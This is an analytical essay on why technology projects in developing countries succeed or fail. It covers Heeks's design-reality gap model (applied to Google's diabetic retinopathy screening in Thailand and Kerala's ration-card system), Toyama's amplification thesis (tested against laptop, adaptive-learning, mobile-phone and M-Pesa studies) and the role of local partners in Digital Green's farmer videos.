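The total can mislead because it gives every dimension equal weight. Suppose a program needs patient records that a clinic has never kept, but fits the clinic perfectly in every other way. It scores 10 for information and 0 for everything else, which puts it in the safest band even though it can't work. The separate scores are more useful than the total because they show a team where the program doesn't fit.

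### Typical gaps, and how people close them

*Causes of E-Government Success and Failure* (Heeks, 2003) identifies three situations in which the gaps tend to be large. One is a country-context gap, where people design a system in one country and install it in another. An aid project in the Philippines introduced a health information system that assumed skilled programmers and project managers, sound infrastructure and demand for the kind of reports an American health organisation would use. The Philippine health service had none of these, and the system failed. Heeks and colleagues call such contrasts between countries stereotypes, and point out that health care in Beverly Hills was also very different from health care in South Central Los Angeles.

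A hard-soft gap arises when designers treat an organisation as a rational machine and ignore its politics, habits and feelings. In a North American intensive care unit, the law required nurses to record a full assessment of each patient within 90 minutes of starting a shift. With paper records, nurses wrote the assessment up later if a critically ill patient needed care first. The new computer system stamped every entry with the time and put it into a legal document, so some nurses avoided it.

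Private-public gaps appear when public bodies adopt systems from companies. British public hospitals took nursing software from American private hospitals, which used it to work out the cost of each patient's care. Fewer than 30 per cent of the British hospitals ever got their nursing systems fully working. There was also a country-context gap, so we can't tell from this case which gap did more harm.

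Heeks, in *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries*, argues that local people can reduce gaps between a system's design and local conditions by improvising. They may change the design, such as by dropping a module nobody needs, or change local conditions, such as by training a clerk or buying a backup battery. Heeks and colleagues recommend that teams observe how people work instead of asking for the official procedure. Nurses at one British hospital told a system's designers that they wrote a care plan for each patient, as their profession expected. In practice they didn't, and the finished software required them to start, which took longer than their old way of working. A team can also "freeze" a dimension, which means deliberately leaving that part of the work unchanged. One British hospital introduced a patient record system successfully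 by keeping changes to culture, work processes, information and finance as small as possible.

People can improvise only when a system allows some flexibility. The paper forms in the intensive care unit allowed sensible exceptions, but the software did not. A machine-learning model can also prevent improvisation if it has a fixed rule about which inputs it accepts.

### A worked example: eye screening in Thailand

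In 2018 and 2019 Google was testing a model in Thailand that checked photographs of patients' eyes for damage from diabetes. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so nurses photographed patients' eyes during check-ups and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's model could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90 per cent.

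Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics using a deep learning system in the Thai provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). The work took eight months and built on a partnership with the health ministry, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

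The researchers found that clinics short of resources could not always produce images that met the model's quality standard. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, the main problems were poorly lit images that the model rejected, slow networks that delayed screening or forced clinics to reschedule appointments, and concern about the time, money and travel that the new process might require of patients. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that between 8 and 39 per cent of images were rejected.

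The table below applies Heeks's method to the clinics as they were then. The scores are illustrative. Neither Heeks nor Google's researchers assigned them, and another scorer would choose somewhat different numbers.

| Dimension | What the design assumed | What the clinics had | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Sharp, well-lit photographs | Poor lighting, and many images below the quality standard | 7 |
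| Technology | A fast, steady connection | Slow networks | 6 |
| Processes | A result and a referral decision during the visit | A nurse's first look, then a specialist's answer weeks later | 6 |
| Objectives and values | Early detection justifies a referral | The same aim, with concern about hardship for patients | 4 |
| Staffing and skills | Nurses who can photograph the eye | Nurses who already did so | 3 |
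| Management systems and structures | An organised screening programme | A national programme and a willing ministry | 2 |
| Other resources | Time and money for repeat photographs and follow-up visits | Few specialists, and patients for whom travel was a burden | 5 |
| Total | | | 33 |

A total of 33 falls in the middle band, where the project might fail totally or might well be a partial failure. If a more optimistic scorer took one point off each dimension, the total would be 26 and the prediction would be a possible partial failure. The ranking of the gaps varies less between scorers than the total does. Information, technology and processes have the largest gaps under most reasonable scorings, so a team would start with them.

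Suppose specialists had agreed to read the photographs the model rejected, so that fewer patients had to travel, and the clinics had got better internet connections. The score for information might then fall from 7 to 4, technology from 6 to 4 and other resources from 5 to 3, bringing the total to 26. Greater accuracy, which AI researchers usually work on, would hardly have changed any of the seven scores. Before the fieldwork, researchers had tested a model of this kind on 25,326 images from the Thai national programme and found that it missed fewer cases than human graders. All of those images were gradable, so the test could not reveal the clinics' biggest problem, which was photographs the model rejected.

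The staffing score is low because the model took over the part of the job that nurses found hardest. Beede and colleagues report that nurses differed in their ability to read the photographs, and that most felt they could tell whether disease was present but not how severe it was. In this respect the design fitted the clinics well, so the study has lessons beyond the problem of bad lighting.

The later record was much better than a score of 33 would suggest. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on a Thai trial with 7,651 eligible patients, which enrolled between December 2018 and March 2020, partly overlapping with the fieldwork. A specialist checked every image as a safeguard. The model was 94.7 per cent accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease, compared with 93.5 per cent for the specialists. It caught 91.4 per cent of such cases, compared with 84.8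 per cent for the specialists.

The trial doesn't show whether patients kept their sight. The clinics referred 31.5 per cent of the patients, some for disease and others for poor eyesight or because the image was ungradable. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the trial, listed open questions, including whether patients are more likely to follow a referral they receive on the spot and whether the model saves specialists any work. The health ministry's medical department has since sponsored another study, *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, which compares screening by AI with screening by health staff. The system was clearly not a total failure, but whether it was a success in Heeks's sense depends on what happened to the referred patients.

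### A system that people used and that still failed

Masiero studied a system with the opposite problem. In Kerala, poor households need a ration card to buy subsidised rice, wheat, sugar and kerosene, and they need a new one whenever they move, the family changes or the pages fill up. By August 2010, an estimated 600,000 applications were stuck. The next month, the state launched a computer system that let people apply online at its Akshaya centres, the public kiosks that Kuriyan and her colleagues had studied some years earlier.

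Masiero interviewed 126 people, including officials, designers and applicants, between November 2011 and September 2012. By then the online form had almost entirely replaced paper, and the centres reported that it was one of their most popular services. Yet applicants still waited a long time, and often the card did not arrive by the date on the receipt. All the applications went to one inspector's office in the state capital, which had too few staff and had not trained them to use the software. The designers had computerised the submission of applications but had done very little about the delays in processing them.

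She calls this an expectation failure, the information systems scholar Kalle Lyytinen's term for a system that people build and use as planned but that doesn't deliver what they expected. Heeks's model can treat the case as a gap in objectives, since applicants wanted speed and the design did not provide it. She objects that this names the gap without explaining where it comes from, and proposes seven kinds of cause: informational, technological, financial, organisational, cultural, historical and institutional.

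Masiero then rules out some of these causes. The designers worked closely with the department and must have known where the delay was. The missing software was simple and affordable, and less technologically advanced states already had it. The remaining explanations were political and historical. Kerala's voters are unusually active, an election was due in 2011, and voters notice a new service at a public kiosk more easily than a faster back office. She infers an electoral motive from the timing and by eliminating other causes, so it is plausible but not certain. Her interviews show disappointment, but without official figures on waiting times she couldn't tell whether the wait got shorter.

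The case is still a serious problem for the scoring method. The system fitted people's habits well partly because it left the hardest part of the process unchanged. Anyone scoring it from the applicants' side would have found small gaps and predicted success, and the prediction would have been right about use. The total score measures how much change a system requires, so it is a better guide to whether people will accept the system than to whether they will benefit from it.

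### Prediction or hindsight?

Heeks and colleagues claimed in 1999 that the seven dimensions were "necessary and sufficient" for understanding these gaps. Heeks has since put that claim to students as an open question. In the teaching notes to his papers, he also asks whether a project has one design and one reality, and whose they are. The Kerala project's score depends on the answer, because a government that wanted a visible service before an election may have got what it wanted.

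Most of the evidence for the model comes from projects whose outcome the analyst already knew. Heeks tested it on six cases from South Asia, Southern Africa, Central Asia and the Middle East, and the hospital examples of 1999 are also retrospective. Someone who knows that a project failed can nearly always find a large gap under one of the model's seven broad headings. The wording of the bands also makes the model's predictions hard to test. "Might fail totally, or might well be a partial failure" rules out very little, and even that prediction no longer applies if the team closes the gaps. Almost any result would have been consistent with the Thai score of 33.

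Heeks describes one project, an epidemiology service, where the approach helped the team reduce its risks. It was relatively successful, but there was no similar project without the scoring to compare it with. *Assessment of e-government projects*, a study of large Indian systems, calls gap analysis useful but inadequate for their complexity, and recommends a separate analysis of the groups that supply a system and those that use it. In *Understanding e-government project trajectories from an actor-network perspective*, Heeks and Stanforth (2007) turned to following a project over time, as alliances around it form and break up.

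A proper test would be cheap by the standards of aid budgets. People with no stake in the outcome would score fifty or a hundred projects before launch and seal the results. Several years later, other people who had not seen the scores would visit the projects and decide which had succeeded. If Heeks's figures are right, a forecaster who predicted some kind of failure for every project would be correct 85 per cent of the time, so the scores would be useful only if they identified the other 15 per cent in advance.

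## Does technology only amplify what people already bring?

Kentaro Toyama explains failure more simply than Heeks does. He claims that technology can only amplify the capacity and intentions people already have, an idea Shi and colleagues passed on to AI researchers. If he is right, fitting a design more closely to local conditions will not make up for a clinic's lack of competent staff.

Toyama presented the argument to general readers in a 2010 Boston Review essay, *Can Technology End Poverty*, and developed it into a theory the next year in a conference paper, *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*. His 2015 book, *Geek Heresy*, draws on more than fifty research projects in India, according to a review by Roberts (2016), *Kentaro Toyama*. The book extends the claim from computers to "packaged interventions", which Toyama defines as any technology, policy or idea that people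 can easily copy in the hope of solving part of a social problem (quoted in Aidnography's *Geek Heresy (book review)*, 2015).

He credits three earlier lines of research. In 1970 Phillip Tichenor and colleagues found that better-off people learned more from the mass media than poorer people did, so the gap in knowledge grew even though the less educated could learn something too. This became known as the knowledge-gap hypothesis. Philip Agre, who studied the internet's role in politics, thought it was a mistake to ask what "impact" the internet has on democracy, because the question assumes the effect has the same direction everywhere. In his view the internet changes nothing by itself but can strengthen forces already at work. Mark Warschauer studied computers in schools in the United States and abroad, and found that they could improve teaching in well-run schools with strong teachers but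 did nothing or caused harm in schools struggling with the basics.

### Why the better-off gain more

Toyama names three mechanisms: differences in access, capacity and motivation. Unequal access is the "digital divide". People with more money can buy, run, repair and replace more technology, and companies design for them. Toyama points out that Africa has an estimated 2,000 languages, but almost all the software used there is in European ones.

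Giving everyone the same equipment would not remove differences in capacity. Toyama asks the reader to imagine an academic and a very poor farmer from a remote village, each with an internet-connected PC and 24 hours to raise as much money as possible for charity. Although the computers are identical, the academic would easily raise more because of her education, contacts and confidence.

People also differ in motivation. In surveys, the main users of village PCs are young men who play games, watch films or look at pornography. Toyama doesn't blame them, noting that well-paid office workers rarely spend their evenings on career advice either. But he thinks people can learn from years of poverty that effort makes little difference. A farmer whose harvest depends on pests, the weather and the local seed merchant has some reason to believe this.

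Toyama concludes that funders are drawn to a "myth of scale". Buying 100,000 PCs is much easier than educating 100,000 children well, so funders expand what is easy to expand and count that as progress. He advises looking for organisations that are already doing good work and using technology to help them do more of it.

He also sees a paradox in ICTD, because a project needs the competent, well-intentioned people it is meant to produce. If a community already had such people, they would find or invent the technology they needed without outsiders pushing it. This argument goes too far, because competent people can lack money, electricity or affordable products, and a fishing village could not have built its own mobile network.

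Toyama's main evidence comes from telecentres. Studies repeatedly found that the best predictor of success was one capable, motivated person who found funds, sought training and kept the centre running. That fits his theory, but it is easy to identify such a person once a centre has survived. Toyama also describes telecentre research as limited in rigour and scale.

### Adding or multiplying

Toyama states the theory in words, but it translates easily into arithmetic. Let capacity stand for what an organisation achieves now. On the additive view, which he rejects:

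outcome = existing capacity + technology

On the amplifying view:

outcome = intent × capacity × technology

Intent is +1 if the people in charge want the result the project is meant to produce, and −1 if they want something harmful, such as bribes. Technology is 1 if nothing changes, and a useful new system raises it above 1. The table uses invented numbers for a system that either adds 3 points or multiplies by 1.5.

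| Where the system goes | Outcome before | Additive view (+3) | Amplifying view (×1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong clinic | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| A weak clinic | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| A village with no working clinic | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| An efficient but corrupt office | −10 | −7 | −15 |

On the additive view, everyone gains 3 points, so even the corrupt office does less harm. On the amplifying view, the strong clinic gains 5 points and the weak clinic gains 1, so the gap between them grows from 8 points to 12. The village gains nothing, and the corrupt office becomes more harmful.

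However, the weak clinic still achieves a fifth of what the strong one does. Toyama goes further and writes that technology makes the rich *proportionately* richer. The formula gives that result only if the multiplier is also larger for the rich, as it would be with unequal access.

Trials can test the two views by comparing gains at different levels of capacity. Gains that rise with capacity favour Toyama's view, and equal gains favour the additive view. If those with the least capacity gained most, both formulas would be wrong, probably because the technology was doing something nobody there had been doing.

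Most of the good trials measure test scores, which complicates the comparison. Scores have no natural zero, so they can't show that one pupil knows twice as much as another, and a different marking scale could turn equal gains into unequal ones. A trial can still show who gained more on a particular test and whether the weakest pupils gained at all.

### One Laptop per Child in Peru

Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced One Laptop per Child in 2005. He hoped to sell governments a sturdy $100 laptop for every pupil, though they ended up paying about $200. He has also said that you can give a child a connected laptop and walk away, an extreme version of the additive view. Toyama disagreed in a debate with Negroponte at MIT. According to MIT News, he said that computers help pupils in schools that are already good and tend to hurt schools that function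 badly.

Peru bought 902,000 of the laptops, more than any other country. Its government started with rural primary schools in the poorest districts and assigned schools to the program at random, so researchers could compare schools that received laptops with similar ones that did not.

*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017) reported on 318 of these schools after 15 months. The program had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, and children used them much more at school and at home. Their scores in maths and language did not improve. An earlier version of the paper (2012) did report some gains in general cognitive skills.

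Supporters could reply that teachers need years to learn to use a new tool. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, tested this in a separate group of 531 schools, using records from 2007 to 2019. By the end of 2009, almost every pupil in the program schools had a laptop. The government later gave laptops to the comparison schools too, which had 0.4 per pupil by 2019. This weakens the comparison for later years, but the findings were the same for the early years, when the gap in laptops per pupil was larger.

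Cueto and colleagues found no academic benefit even after the long wait. For the second-grade exams from 2009 to 2016, they could rule out a benefit larger than 0.05 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores are spread. For comparison, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the ranking to ahead of about 58 per cent of the others. The study also found no effect on later test scores, on finishing school or on going to university. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year fell by 1 percentage point.

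Teachers hardly changed how they taught. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft, reports a survey of 140 schools. The program was supposed to provide 40 hours of training, and teachers in program schools were much more likely to have had some. But they were no better with computers than other teachers, and used computers in class only 0.8 more hours a week. Pupils became clearly better at using the program's laptop, slightly better at using an ordinary PC and no better at using the internet, which most of their schools didn't have.

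Toyama would expect this result, but a disappointing average is also consistent with rival theories. The laptops may have been poor teaching tools. They came with about 200 e-books and 39 applications, including a calculator, a paint program and Tetris, but none of this followed the curriculum lesson by lesson. If the laptops had no teaching value, the additive view would also predict no gain.

Differences between families are more informative. In the draft, delays in finishing primary school were worse for children whose parents or carers had little education, and most of the extra use of laptops for entertainment was in poorer households. These findings support Toyama's argument about both capacity and motivation, but the evidence is weak because they come from side analyses of small effects.

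Two other studies in Peru fit his theory less well. In *One Laptop per Child at Home* (2015), Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues gave about 1,000 of the laptops to schoolchildren in Lima to use at home. If the problem had been rural schools, these city children should have done better, but the trial found no short-term effect on learning either. The other study, which Cueto and colleagues cite, followed Peruvian schools that got internet access. Scores rose by only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations in the first year, but by 0.06 to 0.11 after five years. The schools weren't chosen at random, so something else may explain part of the rise. If the result is right, schools built the capacity to use the technology after they received it, which a formula that treats capacity as fixed leaves out.

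### Software that helped weaker pupils

Learning software that adjusts to each pupil has a much better record than laptops. One of the best-studied programs is Mindspark, from the Indian company Educational Initiatives. It gives pupils a diagnostic test, then sets exercises at their own level, regardless of grade. In an early trial at after-school centres, 314 pupils gained 0.37 standard deviations in maths and 0.23 in Hindi in four and a half months (Muralidharan and Singh, *Adapting for scale*, 2025). These pupils had asked to take part, and the centres existed only to run the program, so it was unclear whether ordinary schools could get the same results.

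Muralidharan and Singh therefore tested Mindspark in public schools in Rajasthan. They randomly assigned 40 schools to receive a computer lab with the software and 40 to carry on as before. The program schools, with about 6,500 pupils, replaced a quarter to half of their maths and Hindi lessons with lab sessions. After 18 months, their pupils were 0.22 standard deviations ahead of the comparison pupils in maths and 0.20 ahead in Hindi. They had learned about 50% more in maths and about two-thirds more in Hindi.

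Pupils with low starting scores gained as much as those with high ones, and poorer children gained as much as richer ones. Weaker pupils in the comparison schools had fallen further behind, so the same gain was a bigger improvement over what they would otherwise have learned. Toyama's theory predicts instead that the strongest pupils would gain most.

The software probably helped because it could teach pupils at very different levels, which a teacher with one textbook can't do. The average eighth-grader in these schools was working at fourth-grade level in maths, and a single class could contain pupils at every level from second grade to eighth. The software was supplying a skill that was missing, which Toyama says technology can't do. The gains did not show up in the schools' own exams, probably because those tested grade-level material that most pupils were not ready for.

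de Barros and Ganimian (2023), in *Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction*, tested this feature separately. All 1,528 pupils in their trial used Mindspark, but only half of them got exercises at their own level, and the others got exercises for their grade. After nine months the two groups were about equal on average, but among the weakest quarter, those with exercises at their own level were 0.22 standard deviations ahead. The result for the weakest pupils is not very secure, because nearly three in ten of all pupils missed the final test and the statistical support was modest.

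A comparison between schools also goes against Toyama. The economist Leigh Linden tested maths software at Gyan Shala, a network of charity schools in the Indian state of Gujarat. J-PAL's *Complement or Substitute* reports that pupils who used the software for an hour a day in place of normal lessons ended up 0.57 standard deviations behind in maths. Those who used it for an extra hour after school ended up 0.28 ahead, and the weakest pupils gained 0.47. De Barros and Ganimian add that the same software had produced sizeable gains in Gujarat's public schools. They attribute the difference to how well the charity taught without the software, which meant its pupils gave up more when software replaced their lessons.

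Other findings support Toyama. The software in the Rajasthan schools depended on a local assistant at each school, who kept the computers working and helped pupils log in. In the third year, each assistant covered three or four schools to save money. Pupils then spent less time on the program and gained less, although each hour seemed to help them as much as before. J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India* adds that use recovered after the organisers noticed the drop and worked with the schools.

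Teachers also affect whether technology helps, but training them doesn't guarantee that it will. Muralidharan and Singh cite a trial in Pakistan where video lessons raised pupils' results when the program trained and involved teachers, and lowered them when it didn't. But *Explaining the Productivity Paradox* (de Barros, 2022) examines an Indian program that gave teachers both continuous training and good videos, and finds that it had lowered pupils' results after eleven months.

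The largest gains come from Andhra Pradesh, another Indian state. Researchers led by the economist Michael Kremer ran a trial there from 2023 to 2025 with 14,000 pupils in 120 schools, according to EducationWorld. Pupils with adaptive software gained nearly two extra years of learning in about 17 months. The University of Chicago's *UChicago Study by Michael Kremer Highlights New Insights for EdTech Research* (2025) attributes this to good software "combined with strong governance". Central Square Foundation (2026), in a guide to the Andhra Pradesh program, also stresses government ownership, clear responsibilities and teacher training. Both explanations may well be right, but every school in the trial was under the same state government, so we can't tell from it how the software would have done under a worse one.

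A different formula fits these trials better than either of the first two:

gain = delivery × value of the software − value of the lessons it replaces

Delivery is the share of the planned time that pupils spend working on the program. Suppose an hour with the software is worth 7 points, and an ordinary lesson is worth 4 in a weak public school and 10 in a good charity school. Replacing a lesson with the software then gains 3 points in the weak school and loses 3 in the good one. Adding an hour of software after school gains 7 in both. But if broken machines and forgotten passwords take up half of each session, the software is worth only 3.5 points, and replacing a lesson loses half a point even in the weak school.

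The numbers are again invented, but the formula accounts for Linden's two results and for the drop in Rajasthan's third year. In the formula, delivery multiplies the technology, as capacity does in Toyama's account, while software can partly replace teaching skill, at least for exercises in maths and reading.

### Phones in Kerala's fish markets

Unlike children in a trial, who use what researchers give them, adults buy phones for their own reasons. In the 1990s, fishermen in Kerala usually sold their catch at their home beach without knowing what other beaches were paying. On 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen at Badagara threw their catches away, although 27 buyers at markets within 15 kilometres would have taken them.

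Mobile coverage spread along the coast in stages between 1997 and 2001, so the economist Robert Jensen could compare sardine markets at 15 beaches before and after it arrived. Before phones, 5 to 8 per cent of the catch went to waste. Afterwards the waste disappeared and prices became almost the same from beach to beach. Jensen concluded in 2007 that both fishermen and their customers were better off. Phones also had an unplanned effect. Fishermen who sold at other beaches discovered that some boat-builders there were much better than the one in their own village, and began to buy from them.

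Many people in ICTD cited Jensen's study as proof of what phones could do. In *Understanding diverse uses of mobile phones and definitions of welfare*, Srinivasan and Burrell (2013) describe fieldwork in Kerala's fishing communities to find out what geographic and political conditions Jensen's result depended on. Their conference paper, *Revisiting the fishers of Kerala, India* (2013), concluded that the fish trade in north Kerala was a special case. Appropriating Technology's *The Invisible Hand(set) & Mackerel Economics* summarises the other influences they found on prices. Fishermen owed money to auctioneers and lenders, cooperatives and market rules limited what people could do, and buyers sometimes fixed prices together and punished fishermen who sold to outsiders. Most fishermen worked on small boats and valued the phone partly for emergencies at sea, a benefit that Jensen's measure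 of welfare left out.

Steyn, in *Kerala project*, reports that fieldwork in 2013 and 2014 did not support the claim that fishermen used phones at sea to find the best price. This is weaker evidence against Jensen than it seems, because he studied the coast more than a decade earlier. If phones had already evened out prices, fishermen would have had little reason to keep calling around. Steyn's finding casts more doubt on Jensen's explanation than on his price data.

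The re-study supports a version of Toyama's argument. A fisherman who has promised his catch to a lender can't act on a better price elsewhere, however good his phone is. The word "capacity" is misleading here because it suggests a personal quality, when the fisherman was held back by a debt and training would not have helped him. Roberts makes a related criticism of *Geek Heresy*, that Toyama says a lot about individual talent and little about the inequalities of race, gender and class that limit what people can do with it.

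### M-Pesa in Kenya

M-Pesa is a mobile money service that the phone company Safaricom launched in Kenya in 2007. Customers hand cash to a local agent, often a shopkeeper, and can then send the money by text message to someone who collects it from another agent. In *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016), the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack compared households that gained many nearby agents in the early years with households that gained few. They estimated that by 2014 M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households out of poverty, about 2 per cent of all Kenyan households, and had helped 185,000 women move from farming into business or retail work.

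The effects were larger for households headed by women, which in Kenya are often poorer than other households. This counts against the prediction that technology widens existing gaps. The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, since agents chose where to open and may have chosen places that were about to prosper anyway. Suri and Jack checked for this and found no sign that it explained their results, but such checks can't rule it out completely.

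### Could any result refute the thesis?

Toyama accepts the research on phones. In his 2010 essay, he called Jensen's work rigorous and explained that phones amplify a desire and ability to talk that people everywhere already have. He added that phones also amplify worse things, such as when a rickshaw puller earning a dollar a day pays a large company to change his ring tone.

The same reply would cover M-Pesa, since Kenyans working in the cities were sending money home long before 2007. It would also cover Mindspark, if the capacity that counts is that of the assistants, the company and the state government. As with Heeks's model, the problem is hindsight, because no result could contradict the theory if the analyst can decide afterwards whose capacity counted. The book also extends the theory to policies and ideas, which leaves even fewer cases outside it.

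It is unclear whether technology only amplifies intentions that people already have. Toyama cites evidence that cable television gave rural women in India more power in their lives, and calls it encouraging. The broadcasters were selling entertainment, and it is hard to see whose existing intention they amplified. Perhaps the women already wanted more independence and television helped them get it. But Toyama also cites studies in which programmes brought rural attitudes closer to urban ones. There the technology helped create the intention, and his amplification formula does not account for that.

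The thesis can be tested if someone names the capacity in advance, and the answer depends on which capacity they name. If capacity means pupils' existing knowledge, the Indian software trials contradict the thesis, because weak pupils gained at least as much as strong ones. If it means households' wealth or social position, M-Pesa probably contradicts the thesis too. The thesis has the best support when capacity means the ability to deliver a program, that is, to keep machines working and people using them. But that evidence comes from a few programs, and the Rajasthan staffing cut was not part of the randomised comparison.

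Few people now claim that spreading technology would end poverty by itself. In the Boston Review forum on Toyama's essay, one respondent who favoured more investment in technology agreed that it would not, and wanted to discuss how technology could help other sectors. Toyama ended his 2011 paper by asking whether the idea of amplification might need adjusting. The remaining disagreement is about how much missing skill a machine can replace, and generative AI has made that question more pressing.

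A better test would compare strong and weak organisations, because Toyama advises funders to start with those that already work well. Researchers would rate the management and staffing of several hundred schools or clinics, then give the same system to a random half of the strong ones and a random half of the weak ones. The 40 program schools in Rajasthan were too few for this test and probably too similar, since they belonged to a group with better buildings and equipment than most public primary schools. If the weak organisations gained as much as the strong ones without extra staff, Toyama's advice would lose most of its support.

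## What do local partners do that an outside team cannot?

Toyama's advice to start with organisations that already work well matches a project he helped to run. In 2006 Microsoft Research India started Digital Green, which made short farming videos with villagers in the southern state of Karnataka. Its first partner was GREEN Foundation, a Bangalore charity that promoted low-cost sustainable farming in 100 villages. Digital Green became an independent non-profit in 2008. *Evidence Review of Digital Green's Video-Mediated Farmer Extension Approach* (Slotznick, Stein and colleagues, 2021) covers 48 research reports on the method, far more than most ICTD projects attract. The research organisation IDinsight carried out the review, and the Gates Foundation paid for it.

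### What a partner contributes

A partner can help choose a problem that people want solved, although it may have its own idea of what they need. GREEN Foundation had worked in the trial villages for two to four years, but fewer than 10 per cent of households had joined any of its programmes. Many of the practices it taught took months to show results. Gandhi, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2009) reported in *Digital Green* that farmers had little interest in videos about these practices until they had tried something that worked sooner. Digital Green later involved villagers in choosing topics. According to *Adapting Agriculture Platforms for Nutrition*, small village self-help groups now identify the community's needs together before filming starts.

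Partners also bring trust, which outsiders can't earn quickly. Farmers in Karnataka judged the people in the videos by their accent, clothes and manner, and asked for the name and village of anyone they saw on screen. They preferred neighbours to highly qualified experts, whose advice had often confused them. Rikin Gandhi, the project's co-founder, has written that even a plastic bucket in a video can prompt questions about its price and where to buy one, which a local person can follow up.

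The partner's contacts determine whom a project reaches. In Bihar, India, Digital Green worked through Jeevika, a state-funded body that organised women from poor households into self-help groups, and 99.6 per cent of viewers were women. In Ethiopia, it worked through government farm advisers and groups of household heads, and only 28 per cent of viewers were women.

Local people know things that no dataset contains, such as the caste rules about wells that Commons Connect's stewards recorded. In e-Sagu, another Indian project, local coordinators photographed each farmer's crop every week and mailed the pictures on a CD to agricultural scientists, who wrote individual advice. In Karnataka, the Digital Green team found that holding a screening at a party politician's house kept some farmers away, which a map would not have shown.

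A good partner can fit a tool into work that people already do. GREEN Foundation's advisers filmed during their normal visits and could make one or two clips each time with little extra effort. Screenings took place in the evening, close to people's homes. By contrast, researchers in Uganda gave farmers a phone number for recorded advice. Calling it was not part of anybody's routine, and only 8.9 per cent of the farmers used it.

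Users often need help after they have agreed to try something. In an early experiment, 16 farmers in Karnataka watched a video about growing azolla, a water fern that enriches animal feed and adds nitrogen to rice fields. Twelve were interested and received the materials. Three managed alone, three asked for a visit to check their work, and the other six needed GREEN Foundation's staff to supervise the whole process.

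Partners can also continue at least some of the work after the outside team withdraws. In Andhra Pradesh, the state government took over choosing topics, running screenings and collecting data on the results, the tasks that most resembled its existing work. Slotznick and colleagues found that Digital Green still trained the video makers, managed the equipment and analysed the data, because the agriculture department had no video unit.

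An outside team could do many of these things if it stayed long enough. Gandhi spent more than 200 days in the field within a year, and the outsiders found a more popular way to teach the charity's own practices. But no one would have paid for them to be in every village several evenings a week, year after year.

### The first trial of Digital Green

Each video showed a real lesson, typically with an adviser teaching a farmer a new technique in the field while a third person filmed. It covered the costs, the steps, the benefits and the questions farmers usually asked. Gandhi and colleagues warn against romanticising the farmers' part, since the expertise usually came from the adviser. The farmer's main contribution was to show viewers that somebody like them was willing to learn. Some farmers adopted a practice partly for the chance to appear on television.

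GREEN Foundation hired a part-time facilitator in each village, who lived there and earned up to $30 a month for meeting agreed targets. Three evenings a week, the facilitator played videos to groups of 20 to 30 farmers, stopped to ask questions, and recorded who came and who later tried the practice shown.

The trial ran for 13 months from April 2007 in 16 villages with 1,470 households. In eight villages, an adviser continued to visit about one day a week to meet farmers and give demonstrations. The other eight had the same visits plus the videos and the facilitator. GREEN Foundation promoted the same seven kinds of practice in both groups, including seed treatment, kitchen gardens and composting with worms. The team tried to balance the groups for population, irrigation and the charity's earlier work. *Adapting Agriculture Platforms for Nutrition* calls the trial randomised, but Gandhi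 and colleagues do not report assigning villages at random.

| | Ordinary farm advice | Digital Green |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per village per year | $840 | $630 |
| Farmers who adopted at least one practice | 11% | 85% |
| Adopters in a village of 200 households | 22 | 170 |
| Cost per adopter | $38.18 | $3.70 |

Digital Green was cheaper per village because, by the team's estimate, advisers spent 20 per cent of their time in the video villages and 80 per cent in the others. This estimate has little effect on the result, because if a Digital Green village had cost as much as the others, $840, the cost per adopter would still have been only $4.94. Nearly all of the tenfold advantage comes from the difference in adoption rates, 11 per cent against 85 per cent.

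The 85 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks because it rests partly on records kept by facilitators who were working towards targets, although the charity's staff made random checks every week. The cost calculations also assume 200 households per village, more than twice the trial's average, so the actual cost per adopter was probably higher for both methods. Gandhi and colleagues called their results preliminary, and Slotznick and colleagues advised caution about the cost figures. IDinsight's *Digital Green Evidence Review Summary* (2024) still repeats the tenfold figure, with a remark about the study's limitations.

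The trial also combined two changes, since the Digital Green villages got both videos and a neighbour who held three meetings a week. A facilitator with posters might have achieved much of the same gain, and the team was starting to test that when it published.

### What later trials found

| Place | What the comparison farmers got | Farming practices | Harvests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnataka, 2007–08 | Weekly visits by an adviser | 85% adopted something new, against 11% | Not measured |
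| Bihar, 2014–16 | The same training from local facilitators, without videos | No change | Up about 19%, but possibly by chance |
| Ethiopia, 2017–18 | Ordinary government advice | Planting teff in rows rose to 21.8%, against 16%, in the first year | No consistent gain |
| Uganda | No training | Small to moderate improvement | Maize yields up 10.5%, total production unchanged |

Toyama was also one of the researchers behind the trial in Bihar. Baul, Karlan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving smallholder agriculture via video-based group extension*, randomly assigned 280 villages to receive videos and 120 to go without. In all of them, Jeevika taught farmers to grow rice with less water by transplanting young seedlings and spacing them widely. The comparison villages had local facilitators who used charts, posters and field demonstrations, so the trial tested only the effect of the videos.

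Farmers who saw the videos followed about one in five of the recommended practices, as did those who had not seen them. The video group harvested 124 kilograms more rice per farm, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Methods less sensitive to a few very large harvests showed clearer gains, especially for farmers with average or small harvests. J-PAL's *Video-based support for small-scale farmers around the world* suggests that the farmers may have carried out the same steps more skilfully, which the survey did not measure. In a draft of the paper, Baul and colleagues (2020) had reported that adoption of the practices also rose.

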